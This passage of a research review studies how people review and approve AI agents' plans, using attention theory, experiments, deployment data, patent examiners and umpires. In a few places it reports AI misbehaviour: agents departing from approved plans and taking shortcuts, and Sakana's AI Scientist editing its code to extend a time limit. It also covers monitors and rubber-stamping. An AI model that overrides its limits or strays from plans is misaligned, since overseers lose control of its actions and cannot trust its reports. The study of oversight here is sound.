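
In their example, delaying task A carries a penalty of 4 per period, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Delaying task B carries a penalty of 1, and its agent has a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. If a third task, C, arrives with a penalty of 0.5 per period and only the person can resolve it, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search, since that agent will probably succeed and leave the person free for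 C. Likewise, whether a reviewer should read an urgent plan first depends on whether its planner could settle the open question by running a test, and on what else is waiting.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other by sharing the person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the rule's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking or searching once before asking. It was only about 1% lower than that of a similar rule that ignored the other tasks, but this difference rose to 12% with 48 tasks.

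They also ran the rule with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers. The rule made no difference when the person was always available and searching was expensive. When the person was available only a quarter of the time, it saved an average of 11% over the rule that ignored the other tasks, though the results varied widely across the ten trials. The person in these tests was a script that always gave the right answer, so the study didn't test how the rule works with tired or mistaken reviewers.

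Wang and colleagues show that an agent should sometimes ask a question sooner when it has other work to do, because it can do that work while waiting for the answer. In one example, the chance that the person has to answer under the best overall policy rises from 50% to 75% when a single unit of other work is added. A planner that is unsure whether it may change the database could likewise ask at the start and write the rest of the plan in the meantime, so that the reviewer doesn't receive ten pages based on a wrong guess.

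## Controlled experiments on attention and plan review

Most of the reviewers in those tests were formulas, scripts or old records. Economists have tested rational inattention on people, using tasks much simpler than reading a plan. Other researchers have asked people to judge AI plans, including some with faults the researchers had planted.

### Counting red balls

Caplin and Dean tested their theory on students at New York University. Each question showed red and blue balls in random positions, and in the first experiment the student had to decide whether 49 or 51 were red. The answer was hard to tell at a glance, but students could find it by counting carefully. Each student answered 200 questions and received the payoff from one of them, picked at random at the end.

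The students were right 62% of the time when a right answer was worth $2 and 77% of the time when it was worth $30. A model in which people have a fixed amount of attention can't explain this. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) also rejects a fixed capacity, because people in its experiments learned more when the incentives were higher. They must have been holding some attention back when the incentives were low.

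In the second experiment, students could choose a payoff of 23 whatever the number of red balls, or an option that paid 21 or 25 depending on that number. They had little reason to count, and they picked the second option only 23% of the time when it paid 25. Caplin and Dean then added a third option, which paid either 40 or nothing. This made counting worthwhile, and students who counted sometimes found that the second option was their best choice. They now picked it 39% of the time when it paid 25. This is the effect predicted earlier for the button that releases a change to all customers.

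The third experiment most closely resembles dividing attention among the parts of a plan. The number of red balls was 29, 31, 69 or 71, so students could see at once whether there were few or many and then decide how carefully to count. Raising the payoff from 1 to 10 for telling 29 from 31 increased accuracy from 67% to 77%. For 69 and 71, accuracy rose from 63% to 68%, an increase that could be due to chance. 75% of the students showed no significant violation of either of Caplin and Dean's conditions for rational attention.

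### A weak response to higher stakes

Similar screens can test the Shannon cost, which predicts exactly how much accuracy rises with the reward. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) found that people respond to incentives, but not in the way this cost implies. Their 2018 draft describes four experiments in detail. In one, 52 students judged whether a screen showed 49 or 51 red balls, with no time limit, and a right answer earned a chance of winning $40. The last column below applies the odds formula to the pooled answers.

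| Chance of winning $40 | Right answers | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 7 |
| 40% | 71% | 45 |
| 70% | 72.5% | 72 |
| 95% | 75% | 86 |

Under the Shannon cost, λ should be the same in every row. At the highest reward, a student with a λ of 7 should get about one question in 700,000 wrong, but the students got one in four wrong.

Pooling the students' answers exaggerates the mismatch with the Shannon cost, because some students did little better than guess at any reward and others were nearly always right. But the mismatch also appears within individual students. Dean and Neligh compared 221 pairs of rewards, each pair for a single student. Accuracy rose significantly less than the Shannon cost predicts in 66 pairs and significantly more in only 8. Still, 81% of students passed Caplin and Dean's two tests, so they behaved as if they had some attention cost. A cost that grows with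 roughly the fourth power of the information fits the pooled answers much better than one that grows in proportion to it.

With a Shannon cost, the reviewer who bore only 40% of the gains and losses approved 63% of faulty plans instead of 8%. When Dean and Neligh cut the reward by a similar proportion, from 95 to 40, errors rose only from 25% to 29%. With λ fixed at 86, they should have risen to 39%. If reviewers respond as these students did, both a smaller personal stake and higher pay would change their error rate less than the formula suggests.

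### Missing the rarer case

In another experiment, Dean and Neligh varied the probability that a screen had 47 red balls rather than 53. They told 54 students the probability and paid $10 for a right answer.

| Probability of 47 red balls | Errors when there were 47 | Errors when there were 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 29% |
| 60% | 12% | 38% |
| 75% | 10% | 40% |
| 85% | 9% | 51% |

Suppose 47 red balls represent a sound plan and 53 represent a faulty one. As the planner gets better, the students miss a larger share of the faults. Rational inattention theory predicts this, and the experiment supports it with students who were neither tired nor misinformed about the fault rate.

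The theory also makes a more precise prediction, that people who are still paying attention stop at the same two beliefs whatever the initial probability. Dean and Neligh checked this for the students who still had a reason to count, and found a significant change in only one of six comparisons. This is weak support, because four of the six comparisons involved ten students or fewer. The theory also predicted that other students would stop counting and always give the more common answer, but only about 30% did.

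In the last experiment, 23 students had to say whether the number of red balls was above or below a dividing line near 50. The payoff did not depend on how close the number was to the line, so the Shannon cost predicts equal accuracy at every distance. Instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each ball further from 50. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) lists several newer cost functions that allow for this.

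### Which earlier results still hold

The value-of-information calculations don't assume any particular attention cost, so these experiments don't affect them. The experiments also don't affect the break-even fault rates or the test for whether a summary is sufficient. They do support several general predictions of rational inattention: people look harder where more is at stake, a new option can prompt them to look, and they miss a larger share of rare cases as those cases become rarer.

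The exact numbers derived from the Shannon cost are much less reliable. They include the thresholds of 0.44% and 39.6% between which the reviewer reads, and the rise from 8% to 43% in the share of faulty plans approved when the planner improves. A team can't estimate λ from one batch of verdicts and use it to predict how the same reviewers would behave at other stakes, since the implied λ rose twelvefold in the table above. The numbers for a loss of 990 are the most doubtful, because they assume a very strong response to stakes.

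Chen and colleagues show that when plans are either sound or faulty, a free summary can't lower decision quality under a family of attention cost functions. But in the experiment with changing probabilities, a cost function outside that family best described 43% of the students. The guarantee may therefore fail for some real reviewers, even those who know exactly how reliable the summary is.

### Free information and paid information

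A summary is free information, and it could replace further reading or encourage it. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, tested this with 156 students in Guatemala and the United States. The students guessed whether a jar of 100 balls held 60 red and 40 blue or the reverse. Everyone saw four balls drawn from the jar for free and could buy up to five more draws. Some saw the free balls before deciding how many draws to buy, some afterwards, and some saw two before and two after.

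The promise of free balls made students buy less often when they had no reason to favour either colour, but more often when they were already leaning towards one. Students who had seen three balls of one colour and one of the other, with no more free balls to come, bought in 34.5% of cases. Those who had seen two balls of the same colour and expected two more free ones bought in 53.5% of cases, even though both groups should have been 69% confident in their guess.

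The difference comes from how many balls a student must buy to have a chance of reversing the guess. At three to one, one or two balls can't reverse it, so buying is only worthwhile if the student buys at least three. At two to nothing, one bought ball could reverse it in combination with the two free ones still to come. Similarly, a reviewer who leans towards approval after reading the summary may see no point in reading one more section. But if a test result is due before the verdict, that section and the result together could change the decision.

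The extra purchases didn't make the guesses more accurate, which the model also predicted. So telling reviewers that a test result is coming might lead them to read more, but there is no reason to expect that alone to improve their verdicts. Aycinena and colleagues also found that students bought more than they should have at nearly every stage. This may not carry over to reading, because the students could see the price of each ball on the screen, while reviewers have no such measure of the effort a page will take.

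People may also respond differently when the free information will come from another person. Rational inattention usually implies that a reviewer can be less careful when a colleague has strong reasons to be careful. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), people instead paid less attention when their partner had the weaker incentive. The practice rounds may have caused this, since people with high-incentive partners also practised for high rewards. Until someone repeats the experiment without that flaw, a team can't assume that adding a careful second reader makes the first one less careful.

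### Trust in sound and flawed plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked 248 people to work with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were flawed. The plan for exchanging currency, for instance, put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. Participants received £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result. Half of them could edit the plans, and half could check and correct each action during execution.

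The second column below shows how many of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

| Task | Trusted the plan | Correct result without user involvement | Correct result with editing and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed) | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card (flawed) | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair (flawed) | 94% | 44% | 52% |
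| Set alarms (correct) | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights (correct) | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct) | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans as often as the correct ones, 87% of the time. If their answers had been decisions to approve or reject the plans, even those who had read the plan would in effect have been rubber-stamping it.

But the participants were less careless than this suggests. The assistant usually completed the credit card task correctly despite the flaw in its plan, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The plan for the Japan trip was correct, but the assistant nearly always chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out, which nobody could have foreseen by reading the plan. Only the currency plan was certain to fail as written. Its flaw was in how it divided the steps. The tutorial had explained this, but someone checking the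 amounts and currencies could easily overlook it.

Editing slightly improved the currency plan but lowered the average quality of all three correct plans, because people changed things that were already right. The alarm task suffered most, with significantly fewer correct results when people could edit. So a reviewer who can revise a plan may introduce faults as well as remove them, which the earlier calculations for repairable faults did not include.

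The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older, weaker model, so its success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The trust figures may still be informative, since flaws in a better model's plans are probably harder to spot. The three flawed plans were also the three that people in a pilot study had considered riskiest, so He and colleagues can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of high stakes.

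People who watch an agent at work can also miss mistakes because they expect it to correct itself. In interviews and trials for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), some participants saw an agent carry on after an error and, for this reason, overlooked the step where things had gone wrong.

### Prompts to question the plan

Researchers have tried for several years to get people to check AI advice, mostly with single predictions instead of plans. Felder and colleagues recount that in earlier studies, explanations made people accept AI recommendations more often whether or not the recommendations were right, but making the explanations easier to engage with could reduce misplaced trust. Forcing people to stop and think also helped, but they tended to dislike the methods that worked best.

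In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to plans. They recruited 214 people online to review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Three plans contained an error, which the draft repeated. One had a wrong step, another lacked a necessary step, and the third had irrelevant steps. Before giving their final opinion, some participants had to say what a step in the plan assumed. Others had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

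The people who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who asked what might go wrong missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. People considered asking what might go wrong more helpful than looking for assumptions, so their opinions did not match the results.

A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts these results. In it, participants prompted to look for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The order of the other groups is also reversed, and people appear more accurate on the plans with errors than on the sound ones, the opposite of the simple averages. One possible explanation is that the statistical model predicted the odds of a wrong answer instead of a right one,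 in which case looking for assumptions would have helped significantly. As published, the study doesn't show whether either prompt is better than none.

### A structured format for coding plans

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners before building Waypoint, their tool for reviewing plans. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed straight through the review. One spent "less than five minutes" on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, and another would read at most a page. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the result.

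Under the theory, reviewers should do much of this when a fault is easy to reverse, but it can still go wrong. One of the five later realised that reading a skipped section would have saved half an hour during deployment. Another practitioner said they had learned from constant requests for confirmation to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The researchers found the ten through their own professional networks, so the interviews show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

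In the Karakeep study, each of the sixteen developers planned one change with Waypoint and the other with an ordinary plan mode, and the order varied. Half the developers used Claude Code and half used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They worked on each plan until they believed the agent could carry it out alone, and they never saw the resulting code.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
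| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Comments and requests of all kinds | 54 | 83 |
| About tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| About what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| About how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

The developers requested 21 rounds of revision in each format, but they asked for different things. With Waypoint, they could attach a comment to the passage it concerned instead of describing the passage in a chat, and they spent less effort on making the plan readable and more on its substance. Seven of the 32 sessions contained no comments or requests.

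Part of the increase may reflect the extra time. Developers made a request about tests or behaviour about once every 8 minutes with Waypoint, compared with once every 10 minutes in the ordinary plan modes. These times include waiting for the agent to rewrite the plan. The format may have worked mainly by leading people to review for longer, which would be useful only if the additional review was worth the time. If the only benefit of that review were to avoid delays like the half hour lost at deployment, it would have to prevent one such delay in about every three plans to make up for the extra ten minutes spent on each.

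The developers felt more in control with Waypoint and better able to judge the plan's assumptions, and 15 of the 16 said it helped them better understand what the agent would do. But their scores on a quiz answered from memory did not differ significantly, though with only three questions it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The developers also corrected more of the intended behaviour and asked for more tests with Waypoint, so the final plans may have deserved more confidence. If the plans had been no better, greater readiness without greater understanding would be worrying.

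Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans and, for comparison, do the tasks 16 times with no plan. All 48 results passed every test the researchers had written for the two tasks. By this measure, it made no difference which plan a developer approved or whether the agent had a plan, so the study can't show that Waypoint improved verdicts.

The tests were also incomplete. The researchers wrote them after the agents had finished, and the tests didn't cover the screens or the search system's background processes. In one run under an ordinary plan mode, the agent stopped after the server work without making the planned web and mobile changes, and the result still passed the tests.

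Waypoint also did better on other measures. Agents fulfilled 31 of the 33 requests that researchers could trace from its plans into the code, compared with 11 of 18 for the ordinary plans. They also wrote an average of 7.6 new tests with Waypoint and 3.3 with the ordinary plans. But six of the seven unfulfilled requests in the ordinary plans were about testing, final checks or working in small increments. Waypoint also instructs the agent to run its checks and record the results while it works, so these improvements may be due more to those instructions than to the developers' review. Waypoint runs also took longer and cost more, averaging 21.7 minutes and $4.15, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 for the ordinary plans.

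### From small studies to everyday review

Experiments can identify causes because the researchers decide who gets which reward, prompt or format. The ball-counting tasks are especially good for this because the right answer is never in doubt and each person answers dozens of similar questions. But the answer is always on the screen, and the students need no special knowledge to find it, so these experiments reveal more about how much effort people make than about what experts notice in a plan.

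Studies with real plans resemble reviewers' actual work more closely, but most are too small to measure how often people catch faults. Suppose a new format raises the share of faulty plans that reviewers catch from 60% to 75%. If 16 reviewers each checked one faulty plan, they would catch about 10 with the old format and 12 with the new one, and chance could easily produce that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 150 reviews of faulty plans per format. If they waited for faults to occur naturally and 5% of plans were faulty, they would need about 3,000 plans per format.

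Planting faults solves this problem but raises the fault rate. Half the plans in the study by He and colleagues and three-fifths of those in the study by Ghosh and colleagues had flaws, far more than a team would tolerate from a planner it used every day. In Dean and Neligh's experiment, the error rate on one type of case rose from 29% to 51% as the probability of that case fell from 50% to 15%. Studies with many planted faults therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would catch faults in everyday use, even if their comparisons between two formats are sound.

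Comparisons between planners can also be misleading when participants judge the plans at different stages. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants accepted or rejected plans for a simple robot task. For two of the four planners, they decided before learning whether the plan was correct, and for the other two, after an explanation or a revision. A higher acceptance rate for one planner might therefore reflect what participants had just learned rather than how well they had reviewed its plans.

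A better test of a format like Waypoint would combine features of these studies. Developers would review plans for code they know, with a few realistic faults at close to the normal rate, and could reject or revise each plan. The researchers would record which faults each developer caught and how many sound plans each rejected. This test would still leave out the effect of habit, since most of these sessions lasted 30 to 90 minutes, while everyday reviewers may have seen months of plans that were nearly always sound.

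## Reviewers observed at work

People who approve AI systems' work every day develop habits that a short experiment can't reproduce. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 used agents daily.

### The plan as a stand-in for the work

The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They drafted plans with it, split the work into small tasks they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." Afterwards, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.

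This shortcut works only if the agent follows the plan. Felder and colleagues cite a study of almost 17,000 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from their plans. If the break-even fault rate is 10%, a developer who knows that a plan is perfect should still read the work unless fewer than one run in ten departs harmfully from the plan.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and they skimmed lists of changes for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when working with unfamiliar tools. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Rational inattention can explain this trust. Unfamiliar code takes more effort to understand, so a reviewer learns less from reading it and relies more on a prior belief that the agent is usually right. The drawback is that developers check unfamiliar code the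 least, even though they are more likely to miss faults in it.

Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. Suppose each agent overlooks a particular restriction 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it only 1% of the time. If both overlook it for the same reason, such as a missing document, they still both overlook it 10% of the time, and their agreement gives the developer no more reason to think the restriction was considered.

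Some of what the developers said fits the prediction that people read more when more is at stake. One read every line of any code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a demonstration. The developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts too. The earlier calculations left out this extra work. In the earlier example, sending a plan back was worth 4, which put the break-even fault rate at 6%. If rereading reduces that value by 3, to 1, the break-even rate rises to 9%.

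Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews show which shortcuts experienced users take, but not how many faults they miss.

### When a correct result is not enough

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The scientists there give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks, like running an analysis or drawing a plot. They examine the results, logs and failures afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously. In some cases an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

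A scientist needs to know both an agent's result and how the agent reached it. A phrase like "removed outliers" can hide a series of judgements about which measurements were errors. A summary that reports only the result therefore fails the sufficiency test even if the result is correct, because the method could still change the verdict. Passi and Singh also recall Sakana AI's system, the AI Scientist. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

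Passi and Singh call the distance between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Reviewing a plan can close only the part between the goal and the plan. To intervene usefully later, the user needs enough knowledge of the system, a view of its actions and some control over it, because a pause button helps only a user who can tell when to press it. Passi and Singh want organisations that deploy agents to give reviewers time, training and authority, so that reviewers don't just take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

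This evidence is descriptive, comes from a single field, and is not independent of the interviews, since Samir Passi worked on both. He is also an author of the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, who raise a longer-term problem. They recall the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the more its operators lose the skills they need when it fails. If this happens to people who review AI plans, their attention cost will rise over the years, but most of the models treat it as fixed.

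### What approval rates leave out

Deployment records cover many more decisions than interviews do. Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues followed the tool HULA at the software company Atlassian for two months in 2024 (*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, 2024). HULA wrote a plan for a programming task, then wrote the code once an engineer had approved the plan.

| Stage | Tasks | Share of previous stage |
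|---|---|---|
| Engineer requested a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer submitted the code to colleagues | 95 | 25% |
| The team merged the change | 56 | 59% |

The 82% approval rate includes plans that engineers had edited or asked HULA to rewrite. The other 18% includes tasks that engineers abandoned. In a survey of 109 users, 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task description, so some engineers may have approved plans they had doubts about.

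That could still have been sensible, because approval only allowed HULA to write code, which the engineer could then inspect and throw away. About 13% of the approved plans led to a merged change. If the other attempts were useless, approving plans saved time overall as long as a merged change saved more than 6.7 times the time a failed attempt wasted. If a failed attempt wasted ten minutes, a merged change had to save more than about 67 minutes. HULA ran on GPT-4, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current agents, but engineers can still approve plans freely if they will check the code carefully later.

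Approval rates also depend on what the reviewer is approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of plans. A plan usually commits the agent to much more than one command does, so the difference is consistent with people paying more attention when more is at stake. But most commands are routine, and a user who rejects a plan may only be asking for an improvement. The figures also leave out people who have stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

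A high approval rate can come from rubber-stamping, good plans or efficient reading. Suppose three reviewers each receive 1,000 plans, 40 of them faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Approval rate | Faulty plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every plan closely | 36 | 14 | 95% | 4 |
| Reads only the riskiest parts | 30 | 20 | 95% | 10 |
| Rejects one plan in 20 at random | 2 | 48 | 95% | 38 |

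All three reviewers have the same approval rate, but the last is rubber-stamping, since the verdicts don't depend on the plans' content. With the usual gain of 10 and loss of 90, close reading is worth 0.6 more per plan than reading only the riskiest parts. If the extra effort exceeds 0.6 per plan, selective reading has the higher net value. A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous, because even a rational reviewer reads less when the planner is better.

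Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing what they do with faulty plans. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests but refused 90.3% of artificial ones in which an agent overstepped its task. The reviewer could therefore approve nearly all real requests and still be screening them.

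Human reviewers did much worse in a similar test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which the company was making the default in place of manual approval, blocked 89% of the same commands.

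The decline within sessions could be due to fatigue of the kind that Turan simulated or to learning. A tester who initially considered all rates of dangerous commands equally likely would expect a rate of 14% after five harmless prompts and 2% after fifty. People who see many prompts in a session may also differ from those who see few. The testers had none of their own code to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, 97% approval in everyday use looks less reassuring when most people approve a clearly dangerous command.

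Some users may also have moved their attention elsewhere. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study, describes experienced users who approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. Their approval rates alone would suggest that they had stopped supervising, but they had partly replaced approval with interruption.

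### Reviewers who see more and more agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reviewers change with experience. It analyses 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects between January and July 2025. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

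| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that formally requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate was 28%, but most of the remaining reviews contained comments without a formal verdict rather than rejections.

Yu and colleagues followed the same people over time, so the rise in approval of agents' changes can't come only from lenient newcomers replacing strict reviewers. General leniency doesn't explain it either, because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June. The agents' changes also didn't get smaller. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the period, so reviewers may have approved more because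 the code was better.

They think habituation is more likely, because the people whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. They expect reviewers with justified trust to approve more but inspect as thoroughly as before. But under rational inattention, a reviewer who correctly believes that faults have become rarer should also read less. Better code also leaves less to comment on. The drop in comments is therefore about equally consistent with habituation and justified trust.

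The median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect this was because changes waited longer in a queue, not because people spent longer reading them. If so, reviewers may also have read less because more work was waiting, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model.

A follow-up on the same data slightly weakens the case that reviewers were rubber-stamping. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined about 10,000 of them and found no decline in variety of vocabulary, references to specific code or requests for action. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Individual writing styles drifted over time, though in different directions for different people. The two studies share a lead author and a dataset, so the second does not independently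 confirm the rise in approval.

These reviewers had more evidence than someone reading a plan, because they could run and test the finished code. To tell habituation from justified trust, researchers would need to record the defects that later appeared in approved changes, or plant faults.

### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examiners have approved or rejected long technical documents for more than a century. The applicant writes the document and gains from approval, as an AI planner may. The examiner has limited time to search earlier inventions and decide whether the new one deserves a patent.

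In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), Mark Lemley defended brief patent examinations. American examiners spent an average of about 18 hours on an application, and at most about 2% of patents led to a lawsuit. Doubling the time would therefore add 900 hours of examination for each patent that went to court. Most patents never affect anyone but their owner, so Lemley thought it cheaper to let courts look closely at the few that matter.

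The argument applies to AI plans when a later check can catch a fault before it does much harm. In the running example, suppose tests catch 80% of the faults that a reviewer lets through, and the loss from repairing each caught fault is only 5. The average loss from approving a faulty plan falls from 90 to 22, and the break-even fault rate rises from 10% to 31%. A later check can't replace the reviewer if the plan deletes records that nobody can restore.

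In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) studied whether examiners' time is really so unproductive. The US patent office expects examiners to work faster with each promotion, so a senior examiner gets about half as much time per application as a junior one. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions. With less time, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

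This is what the theory predicts when attention becomes scarcer and approval is the easier verdict. The comparison is between the same examiner's decisions before and after a promotion, so it doesn't depend on differences between strict and lenient people. Examiners also gain experience over a career, but they gain it gradually, whereas their time allowance drops at each promotion. Some promotions also give examiners more authority to act without a supervisor, so time may not be the only thing that changes.

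In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman repeated Lemley's comparison of costs and benefits with better data. They concluded that giving examiners more time would save more in later disputes and other expenses than it would cost. They don't dispute Lemley's view that most patents don't matter, but a small share of costly mistakes can justify more time for every application. Similarly, whether a team should spend an extra ten minutes reviewing each plan depends on how many serious faults that time would catch, not on how many plans turn out to be harmless.

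Patent examination resembles plan review more closely than most settings where researchers have good data. In both, rejection makes more work for the reviewer. An examiner who refuses an application has to explain why, and the applicant can then amend it and argue, much as a developer who rejects a plan has to write comments and then read a revised version. But the patent office sets an examiner's time allowance, while many developers decide for themselves when to stop reading.

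### Umpires and important pitches

In baseball, when a batter lets a pitch go by, an umpire must say whether it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate. Cameras record where each pitch went, so researchers can identify the umpire's mistakes. How much a call matters depends on the state of the game.

In *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field*, Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2021) found that umpires put more effort into calls with higher stakes. Effort on earlier calls led to more mistakes later, but this effect disappeared after the short break at the end of an inning. Umpires also paid less attention to current calls when they could expect more important ones soon, as if saving their attention for those.

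The comparison relies on changes in the stakes that the umpire doesn't control. Pitchers and batters also behave differently at tense moments, so the comparison has to allow for how hard each pitch is to judge. The findings support the prediction that umpires attend more closely when the stakes are higher, and they suggest that attending closely to one decision leaves less attention for later ones. In the ball-counting experiments, by contrast, students evidently had attention to spare. People may be closer to the limit of their attention during a long baseball game than in a short laboratory session.

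These effects are probably not the same size for plan reviewers, who can reread a plan or ask a question, as for an umpire, who has a fraction of a second to judge a single movement and can't look again. But if reading plans also uses up attention that short breaks restore, a reviewer with several plans should take breaks between them and read the riskiest soon after a break.

### Officials whose calls can be overturned

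From 2026, batters, pitchers and catchers in Major League Baseball could challenge a call and have an automated system decide. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 8,447 challenges, of which 53.6% succeeded. They also compared the umpires' calls with those from the previous eleven seasons. The boundary at which umpires switched from "ball" to "strike" moved further towards the automated system's boundary than the earlier trend would suggest. Their consistency in applying it mostly continued its earlier trend.

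In the theory's terms, the umpires changed their threshold for a verdict more than the precision of their judgement. The league introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time, so Lee and colleagues can't attribute the whole shift to the threat of a challenge. Umpires also adjusted after the system overturned a call, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. They got this feedback only when players challenged a call, and players left many mistaken calls unchallenged.

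Since 2006, players at many tennis tournaments have been able to challenge a line call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then shows where the ball landed. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the officials' original calls in 698 men's matches. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed before players were allowed to challenge calls, so the researchers could measure mistakes in the same way with and without review.

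With review, officials became more willing to call a close ball in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was about 25% without review and 8.6 percentage points higher with it. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with review. Closer watching alone should have made both kinds of mistake rarer.

The rules suggest why. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over and the winner is clear. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Because a mistaken "out" call causes officials more trouble, the theory predicts that they will require stronger evidence before calling a ball out. Within matches, officials also shifted their calls to avoid the kind of mistake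 that Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and the shift was larger after a mistaken "out" call.

Tournaments didn't adopt the system at random, and nearly all the matches without review came earlier. Almog and colleagues found that the balls' speeds and landing places were similar in matches with and without review. When they compared only tournaments that appeared in both groups, the contrast between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant, so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size.

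A later check might also make people careless, because an initial mistake then does less harm. A reviewer who knows an automated monitor will examine the agent's actions has the same reason to read less. Almog and colleagues found no sign of this in tennis. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the overall rate of mistakes was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, and the uncertainty in that estimate makes an increase of more than about half a point unlikely. The prospect of public correction may have kept officials careful. A monitor that quietly fixes a reviewer's mistakes would not provide that incentive.

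The value of a check therefore depends on how people respond to it. If both kinds of uncorrected mistake are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, Almog and colleagues calculate that the officials' response justifies spending about 32% more on the system. If an uncorrected "in" mistake is more than about four times as harmful as an uncorrected "out" mistake, the response makes the system less valuable.

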